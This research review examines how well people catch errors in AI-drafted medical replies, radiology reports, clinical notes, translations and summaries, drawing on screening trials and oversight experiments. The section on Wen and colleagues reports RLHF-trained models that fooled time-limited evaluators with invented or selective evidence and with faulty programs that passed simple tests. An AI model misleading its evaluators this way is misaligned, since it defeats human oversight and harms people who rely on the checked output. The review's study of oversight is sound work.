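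The radiologists in that study had the specific task of logging errors. They logged an average of 0.1 errors in reports with no planted errors, 1.3 in reports with one or two, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. These averages don't establish a catch rate, since some of the logged errors may not have been planted ones, but they suggest that experts can find a good share of the errors in a draft when that is their whole job. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, by contrast, also had to get 18 replies ready to send.

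### Whether drafts save effort without loss of accuracy

The case for AI drafts is stronger when the alternative is a short reply that a busy doctor types from scratch. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited an AI draft directly, and a third gave the AI instructions for changing the draft.

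Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts. The surgeons who wrote the answers may have left out important points when they had to type everything themselves. One said that when writing from scratch, they always wondered whether they were forgetting something.

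The surgeons took an average of 27.9 seconds per answer when they edited drafts directly, compared with 52.0 when they wrote from scratch. But they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing a new answer. Nearly all the savings came from the 110 drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each. If any of those 110 contained errors, part of the time saved came from not correcting them.

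At least some unedited drafts contained advice the surgeon would not have given. One surgeon would have said to wait two weeks before washing one's hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". That might be a harmless difference in practice between surgeons, but it means an unedited draft does not always reflect the reviewer's own judgement, even when the reviewer noticed the difference.

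Giving the AI instructions did not make corrections faster. Surgeons took an average of 85.3 seconds on answers they changed this way, and five times the AI carried out an instruction wrongly, for example by deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The software highlighted each change, which helped the surgeons notice these mistakes.

Radiology studies often measure reporting time and accuracy separately. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a paper on a model that drafts CT reports, gives an average reporting time of 26 minutes without AI and 13 with it, but the researchers did not evaluate the final reports' accuracy. Other studies have compared the drafts themselves with radiologists' reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found a wrong sentence in 12.3% of AI reports and 11.0% of radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow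 Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

These comparisons suggest that starting from a draft doesn't necessarily make the final report worse, but they can't show whether a radiologist's approval improves it.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) points out that a poor draft adds to the doctor's work if the doctor rewrites it, and gives the patient a poor reply if the doctor sends it unedited. Better drafts reduce both problems, and newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point quality scale, the drafts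 built into Epic, a widely used health-record system, averaged 2.95. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need much less editing.

Cao and colleagues did not measure how long editing took or whether the replies were safe.

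## Experiments that give or withhold context

In the experiment where physicians let through two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts, they all saw the same messages, so the results could not show whether more context about each case would have helped. Radiologists have tested the effect of context since at least 1963 by reading the same images with and without the patient's history.

### Reading scans with and without the patient's history

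Loy and Irwig reviewed such experiments in 2004 and concluded that clinical information makes readers more accurate. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, extended the search to 2019 and reached the same conclusion from 20 studies, 16 of which measured accuracy. In most of them, radiologists read one set of images twice, with more information on one occasion than on the other. Three of the experiments give an idea of the range:

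| Images | What the readers learned | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A history that suggested the abnormality, instead of an unrelated history | 38% of abnormalities found | 84% found |
| X-rays of injured limbs | The exact site of the symptoms, instead of a phrase like "injured hand" | 72% of readings correct | 80% correct |
| X-rays of feet with subtle fractures | A drawing of where it hurt, in addition to the written history | 67% of fractures found | 73% found |

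The first result comes from only seven cases, with findings that were hard to see. In an experiment with 247 chest X-rays, giving five readers a general clinical history made no clear difference. Specific information may help more because the reader then knows where to look. For example, a radiologist who knows which finger hurts can examine that finger closely.

Two experiments outside the review also found improvements of different sizes. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists were right about whether a scan showed a primary tumour 77% of the time without clinical information and 87% of the time with it. But *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists improved only from 77% to 80%. It warns that people may overestimate the harm from missing information. Tudor's radiologists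 always had the information on the second occasion, so practice could explain part of that small gain.

#### When the history misleads

A history can also lead readers to report things that are not there. In the chest X-ray experiment with the largest gain, readers raised nine false alarms, all suggested by the history. In another experiment, four radiologists read ambiguous chest X-rays of children. When a normal X-ray came with a history suggesting bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, they reported more signs of disease. The history made no clear difference on X-rays of children who did have bronchiolitis, and overall the readers did slightly worse with it.

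Incorrect context can also mislead reviewers. Castillo and colleagues describe a study of 50 CT scans in which the doctor's request contained incorrect information in five cases. In three of those cases, the reports became less accurate after the radiologists read the request.

Some of the benefit in these studies could therefore come from readers becoming more willing to call an image abnormal, but that can't explain all of it. In an experiment with eight readers and 109 X-rays, accuracy across all possible cut-offs rose from 0.75 to 0.84 with the history, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Lowering the threshold for calling an image abnormal would not, by itself, have improved this measure.

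#### When the history arrives, and what it asks

Nine readers in another experiment judged 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. On the same scale, they scored 0.745 when they learned the history before looking at the image, 0.693 when they learned it afterwards, and 0.675 when they never learned it. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

A doctor who reads an AI's draft before opening the patient's record also gets the context late, but the record may help that doctor more than the history helped these readers. A history mostly helps by guiding where readers look on an X-ray, and these readers had already finished looking when they got it. Warfarin on a medication list is a reason not to recommend ibuprofen, whether the doctor reads the list before or after the draft.

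Some requests give no new facts about the patient but ask a specific question. Six radiologists read 79 scans of the neck. None of their reports described abnormalities in the arteries that run through the neck bones when the request listed only symptoms, but all of them did when the request asked about those arteries and defined an abnormality, even though the images contained the information in both cases. This supports giving reviewers a list of what a draft must cover.

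Earlier images are another form of context, since they show whether a shadow on a mammogram is new or has been there for years. In *Importance of Comparison of Current and Prior Mammograms in Breast Cancer Screening* (2007), Roelofs and colleagues asked experienced radiologists to read the same screening mammograms with and without the earlier ones. The radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy cases more accurately when they had the earlier mammograms.

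### AI predictions and clinical history, varied separately

None of these experiments involved an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied the patient's history and the AI's output separately, which makes it possible to compare what each contributes. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions:

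- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results)
- the X-ray with the AI's predictions
- the X-ray with both

The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

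Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Results from the two smaller groups show how a radiologist's judgment of the same patient changes between conditions.

Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. AI assistance made no clear difference on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history also did not detectably improve their use of the AI, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that more context will help reviewers decide when to overrule a machine.

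A gain of 4% is small, and the comparison may even overstate the benefit of the history, because the five specialists who set the standard had also read it. The experiment's advantage is its realism, since its radiologists agreed with the standard about as often as those who had originally read the X-rays in hospital.

#### Why the radiologists used the AI poorly

The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. This improved their judgements when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worsened them when its prediction fell in the middle of the scale, and the two effects cancelled out.

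Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(AI factor)

A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. The AI factor is the probability of the AI's prediction if the abnormality is present, divided by its probability if the abnormality is absent. For someone who combines the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI factor includes only what the AI adds to what the person already knows.

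The researchers estimate *d* at 0.88 and *b* at 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The model also fits best when the researchers assume that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%. The AI gives 40%, which on its own would multiply the odds of an abnormality by six. If the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, the radiologist should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to 32%.

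People's judgement got worse because they counted the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight would not have done this, because they would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough.

These results can be reconciled with the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice too readily. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight when it adds something new and too much when it only repeats what the radiologist saw. The radiologists also varied widely, and 48% of them did better with the AI. Earlier experiments mostly measured what happens when the machine is wrong, while this one measured the average effect of an AI that was usually right.

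Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. The radiologists in their study saw the AI's probabilities beside an image, rather than a draft to approve. Still, the conclusion counts against the assumption that showing an AI's answer to a well-informed person always improves the decision.

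### Where the evidence against an error lies

Those radiologists could at least see the whole X-ray. When an organisation divides a task among reviewers, each sees only a piece, and some errors are not visible in any one piece.

People who check translations already sort errors into types that take different amounts of context to catch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automated checker that makes separate passes for fluency, accuracy and consistency. The fluency pass uses the translation alone, while the consistency pass uses the whole document. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) gives the example of a character called both "Piotr" and "Peter". Each name is acceptable on its own, so a reader has to see both to notice the error.

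The same division works for other AI-prepared work:

| Where the evidence lies | In a translation | In a reply to a patient | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fragment | An ungrammatical sentence | A dose ten times too high | Knowledge and attention |
| In an adjoining source | A fluent sentence that changes the meaning of the original | Ibuprofen for a patient whose medication list includes warfarin | The source, and time to check it |
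| Only in the relation between fragments | "Piotr" in one passage, "Peter" in another | Two replies that each recommend a safe amount of paracetamol, but together exceed the daily limit | A view of the fragments together |

An error's place in the table depends on how somebody divides the work. If the clinic's software shows the medication list beside the draft, the fragment includes the evidence against the ibuprofen. If two doctors each approve one reply about paracetamol, the patient can still take too much even when both doctors are careful. Similarly, each of an AI agent's commands may look harmless to a reviewer who can't see the plan behind them.

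### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested how well people judge an argument when each person sees only one step of it. The experiment was part of a programme on *factored cognition*, the idea of dividing difficult thinking into small pieces that different people can do separately. Ought wanted to learn whether people could supervise AI systems whose work is too large for any one person to check, but people did all the work in this experiment.

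For each argument, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with smaller claims and backed those with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Judges then saw a single step, such as one smaller claim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. An argument failed if the judges rejected any of its steps.

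With the most cautious scoring rule, this method rejected 24 of 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of 24 true ones. Ought chose that rule after seeing the results. Under a different rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. The format made such gaps harder to notice because the second expert could answer only with quotes, which can't show that something is missing.

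One false claim said that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The rest of the review showed that they were immature people in their twenties (one had graduated from college), but the second expert found it hard to show this in a short quote. If *q* is the quotes and *t* is the full review, Ought describes such cases as

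P(claim | *q*) > 0.6, but P(claim | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A judge who accepts the claim because of the quotes has reasoned correctly from what was on the screen, so more care would not help.

Not all of the nine failures were like this, and Ought had no comparison group that judged the same arguments with the full review. The experiment therefore shows how dividing the work can hide an error, but not how many errors it hides. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists another project, Relay Programming, in which people took turns working on programming puzzles. The groups struggled, but the puzzles or the software may have been the cause.

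#### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to AI output in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book. People could judge each summary against the text it condensed without reading the whole book.

This made supervision much less work, but someone judging a later step had only the earlier summaries to compare it with. If an earlier summary left out a murder, the next one could be faithful to its source and still get the plot wrong. People who had read the books gave about 5% of the best model's summaries a score of six out of seven, which was roughly the average score for human-written summaries. The project measured the quality of the summaries but did not measure the share of errors that judges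 caught at each step.

Ought later had language models do the small pieces of work, for example in judging the evidence from medical trials. AI models can now take in a whole book at once, which removes one reason for splitting it up, but the person who checks the summary still can't read the book in a few minutes.

### Reviewers who see a whole document

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, varied how much of a translation reviewers saw. Ten professional translators marked errors in Korean translations of English news, social media and literary texts. Nine machine systems and one human source had produced the translations. The translators saw some passages alone and others within the full document. The researchers also showed them documents patched together from different systems' translations, so that names, terms and tone no longer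 matched.

| | Errors marked per passage | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 2.36 | 76 seconds |
| Passage within its document | 2.31 | 61 seconds |
| Passage within a patched document | 2.37 | 56 seconds |

The translators worked faster when they could see the document, but they did not mark more errors, even when it had been deliberately made inconsistent. Yet people can notice such inconsistencies. Three raters compared matching passages and had to choose which read like the work of a single translator. They chose the ordinary passage over the patched one 87% of the time.

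Kim and colleagues blame the marking form, which asked for errors and a score for each passage but had no place to record a fault in the document as a whole. An approval screen with one button per fragment might have the same weakness. Reviewers may need to be asked about the whole document as well as shown it, much as the radiologists described the arteries only when asked about them.

The translators' counts do not give a catch rate, because nobody knew how many errors the passages contained. The experiment also covered only one pair of languages and one kind of inconsistency. Patching documents together can't produce other errors, such as a pronoun that a system has attached to the wrong person.

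None of the experiments described earlier, on AI-drafted patient messages, clinical notes or scan reports, varied how much of the case reviewers saw. They show that reviewers miss errors, but not how many of those errors the same reviewers would catch if they saw more.

### Context without the time to use it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators the relevant text but little time to read it. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This training could make a model's answers more convincing without making them correct more often.

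In one task, 35 evaluators saw a question, two possible answers, the model's argument for one of them and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage. In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests.

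| | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with training on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, with training on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, the models' answers and programs were correct hardly any more often, but the evaluators caught between 30% and 35% of wrong answers, down from between 53% and 59%. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented or selective evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests the students tried.

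A lack of time probably explains these approvals better than missing information or inattention does. The passage contained the information evaluators needed, since groups of three to five readers without a time limit had established the right answers from it. The evaluators also made an effort. They used the full three minutes, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training.

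The claim that ordinary training causes the problem is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. Their criticism does less to undermine the figures from before the training, when evaluators already approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs. These figures cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, and those tasks may have been harder than average.

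Other researchers had tried to help evaluators by giving them AI-written test cases, AI critics and debates between models. Wen and colleagues note that most of this earlier work did not test the methods on subtle, misleading errors.

The students who judged the programs had a description of what each one should do, but programmers who review a colleague's change may know much less about its purpose. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), interviewed and surveyed programmers at Microsoft and found that the main difficulty in reviewing a change was understanding it and its context. Their study can't show how many more faults a better-informed reviewer would find, because they didn't give the background to some reviewers and withhold it from others.

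## Studies in working clinics: screening trials and records of edits

The best evidence that people can work well alongside AI in practice comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on examinations that scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. They therefore had a pre-filled output, like the readers in the experiments who were misled by missing marks.

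*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

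| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers than without it, so the number of false alarms was nearly the same (772 with AI, 765 without). They also did 44% fewer readings.

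Lund University announced a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other, counting both screening and interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have been found at a later screening round or never. If the AI-supported group had also had 355 cancers, 82 of them interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77%.

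Even on that cautious reading, a programme that cut its radiologists' readings by almost half lost no detectable accuracy.

### An alert after the reader's own verdict

In the German study PRAIM, radiologists gave their own verdict before they saw the AI's strongest warnings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either saw something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her.

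The software tagged examinations it classified as clearly normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious examinations. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the verdict. At least for the alerts, the software enforced the safer order of looking first and consulting the software afterwards, which Strigini and colleagues had doubted readers would keep to.

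With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The safety-net alerts may account for most of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict in 1,077 of those cases. The conferences then recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. These cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

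The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, so they did not always follow the software. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, but plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read examinations it had tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers changed their analysis to correct for this, and the 17.6% increase in detection depends on that correction. Much of the increase also came from cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. At least one of the researchers works for Vara, which makes the software.

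### AI in place of one reader

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD covered about 55,000 women, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. Two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms, and the radiologists could not see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high enough AI score sent a case to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist was suspicious. The researchers could then compare what different combinations of readers would have found in the same women.

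*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Neither difference was clear, but both results ruled out a substantial loss in cancer detection. Eisemann and colleagues add that the radiologist and the AI together would have recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists.

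Adding a radiologist to the AI increased detections by about 6% of the number that two radiologists find. This is a rare estimate of what a person contributes beyond the AI, but this radiologist could not see the AI's verdict. A radiologist who approves or rejects that verdict might contribute less.

### The earlier promise of computer-aided detection

*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of CADET II, an English trial of 31,057 women. The trial compared two readers with one reader who used an older kind of mammogram-marking software. Radiologists read most of the women's mammograms both ways. The single reader with software found 198 of 227 cancers and the two readers found 199, but the single reader recalled somewhat more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

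Large American studies of computer-aided detection software in routine mammography found no benefit. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, without a clear gain in sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. Radiologists who read mammograms both ways had lower sensitivity when they used the software.

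CADET II tested whether software could replace a second reader, while the American studies tested whether it helped a reader working alone. But if a second reader finds extra cancers and software can replace that reader, the software should also help someone working alone. The conflicting results probably have more to do with the setting than with this difference. The English readers were taking part in a trial, in a programme that recalls few women, while the American radiologists recalled far more and used the software however they liked.

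Newer AI has since done better in a screening programme where, as in the United States, one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the study, AI-STREAM, which took place in South Korea. Cancer detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not clearly change. The older software's history is still a reason to check whether MASAI's result holds elsewhere. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a much larger trial, EDITH, has begun in the United Kingdom and will invite nearly 700,000 women.

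### Why these trials do not give a catch rate

The same result in a screening trial can come from very different amounts of human checking.

Two clinics could each screen 100 women with cancer and find 80 of them, a sensitivity of 80%, even if their radiologists differ in how many of the AI's misses they catch. At the first, the AI might flag 75 cancers, and the radiologists accept all of these and find 5 of the 25 it missed (20%). At the second, the AI might flag only 50, and the radiologists accept all of these and find 30 of the 50 it missed (60%). If a faulty update made the first clinic's AI miss 50 cancers too, and the radiologists there still caught 20% of the misses, the clinic would find only 60.

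MASAI's main results can't show which clinic it resembles. The trial also changed several things at once, including the number of readers, the marks and the mix of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting examinations by risk gives radiologists lists with an unusual share of cancers, which may change how readily they recall women. In MASAI, this might have made them more alert to the examinations that scored 10 and less alert to the others.

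PRAIM comes closer to measuring how well people catch the AI's misses. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, but radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. These figures are not yet enough to calculate a catch rate, which also requires the number of cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

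The comparison group offers a rough check on whether the tag made radiologists less careful. They did not seem to become less suspicious, since they sent 5.2% of the examinations tagged normal to a conference in the AI group and 5.1% in the comparison group. But they found fewer cancers among these examinations in the AI group, at 0.13 per 1,000 compared with 0.23. That difference rests on just 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists may have moved doubtful cases to their usual software, so it justifies little more than a close look at these examinations in the follow-up.

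Checking examinations tagged normal also added very few cancers to the total. Those 20 cancers were about 1% of the 1,679 that radiologists found in the AI group, and finding them meant recalling 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Even careful review can make little difference when the AI is rarely wrong on the cases being reviewed.

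### AI drafts of X-ray reports

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafts in live use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system around Chicago. Radiologists could open a draft for any X-ray and edit it before signing. The researchers compared 11,980 reports that began as drafts with an equal number the same radiologists wrote before they had the AI. Average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160.

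Other radiologists reviewed 800 of these reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. They found no clear difference in accuracy or number of omissions. Corrections after signing were equally rare, with 17 among the reports that used drafts and 16 among the others.

This is better evidence than the small experiment by Acosta and colleagues, because the patients were real and the drafts contained the AI's own mistakes. Radiologists also seem to have edited the drafts a good deal. The typical number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. But radiologists could decide when to use a draft, and may have skipped the worst ones. The reviewers judged the signed reports, so their ratings don't show how many errors the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed.

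In a separate part of the study, the researchers tested, without alerting any doctors, whether the AI's drafts could identify patients with an unexpected collapsed lung that needed urgent attention. Radiologists had reported 33 such cases, and the AI had flagged 24 of them. In the other nine, the radiologist reported a collapsed lung that the AI's draft did not flag, but the radiologist may never have opened the draft. Any collapsed lung that both the AI and the radiologist missed would not be among the 33.

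### Draft replies to patients

Clinicians did not use most AI-drafted replies, at least in early systems. Hu and colleagues found that clinicians used 12% of drafts at one health system and an average of 20% at another. At a third, the share rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later period, when nurses had joined the doctors. Clinicians there used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Clinicians' low use of drafts is somewhat reassuring after the experiment in which many physicians sent faulty drafts unedited. Physicians there received a draft for every message, while clinicians at work can ignore one that looks useless. But low use does not show that clinicians are good at spotting errors. A doctor may skip a sound draft because typing one line is quicker, and still send a dangerous one because it reads well.

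Drafts also take time to read. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, 52 of whom received drafts, in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024). With drafts, physicians spent 22% more time reading before they began a reply and their replies were 18% longer, but the time they spent writing did not clearly change. The extra reading came to about five seconds per message, which might be enough to discard a poor draft but leaves little time to check a plausible one against the patient's record.

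Some physicians clearly did more than skim the AI drafts. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the opening sentence and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, so an examination should come first.

By default, each draft ended with a statement that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. Because this statement appeared before the doctor had read the draft, its presence in a sent message is not evidence of review.

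A larger 2026 analysis covered 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a rural health system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that AI drafts often differed from what clinicians would write. They were too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested a change of diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

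That physician caught a missing-content error by asking for context that neither the message nor the draft supplied. This one case doesn't show how often other physicians sent the advice about diet. The researchers also judged drafts against clinicians' actual replies, so a draft could count as a poor match because it included useful advice that a busy doctor had left out.

### What edits to visit notes can show

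*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians in a pilot at UC Davis Health in California left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. The median change was 9% of the words. Of the 356 notes the physicians rated, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that they thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

The 14.9% of notes left unedited may include some that physicians checked, because a log of edits doesn't show whether someone read a sound note closely or signed it without looking. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they rated, so a careful physician could have left far more than 14.9% unedited.

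Edited notes are just as ambiguous. At the same rates, about 53 of a thousand notes would contain a potentially serious error and 851 would have some edit. The physicians might have corrected all 53 errors, or they might have changed only wording and corrected none, so the figures fit any catch rate from zero to 100%. In the experiment with planted errors, several physicians edited each faulty reply without fully correcting the mistake.

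The number of words changed is also a weak measure of whether physicians catch errors. One UC Davis note included a mistaken instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which a physician could fix by deleting a few words. Another physician might rewrite half of an accurate note to suit a personal style. On average, individual physicians changed anywhere from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, and ear, nose and throat specialists changed about four times as much as family doctors. The specialists may have been more careful, or the software may have written worse notes for their field.

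The content of the edits is more informative. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at UC Irvine. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications, and 7% tone or expressions of certainty. Some edits corrected facts, and others added detail, such as changing "cramping" to "cramping at night".

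Clinicians who make changes like these have read at least part of the note and compared it with what they know. But Guo and colleagues selected only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages don't cover unedited notes. Edits can prove that someone caught particular errors, but finding the errors that nobody noticed would require comparing the signed note with a recording of the visit.

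In Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues' *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), 56 hospital staff in Romania who regularly used AI for documents said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line, which leaves almost a third without a full check. Those who trusted AI more reported checking less. Respondents may have overstated how much they check.

### Reviewers who were in the room

A physician's memory of the visit is especially useful for catching omissions. One of the most serious errors at UC Davis was a note that left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. The physician could notice the omission because they had heard the patient's account, but a colleague who saw only the note would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

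Memory is an imperfect source, however. Half of the UC Davis ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. By then, a physician may have seen a dozen other patients.

Reviewers who were not with the patient have to rely on other sources. A radiologist has the scan. A doctor answering a message has the patient's words and the medical record, but has to write back to learn anything else. The UC Davis and UC Irvine results can't show how well someone would review an AI's account of a conversation they did not hear.

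A trial in China tested a similar situation, except that the doctor saw the patient immediately after reading the AI's report. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to go straight to a specialist or to talk to an AI chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.

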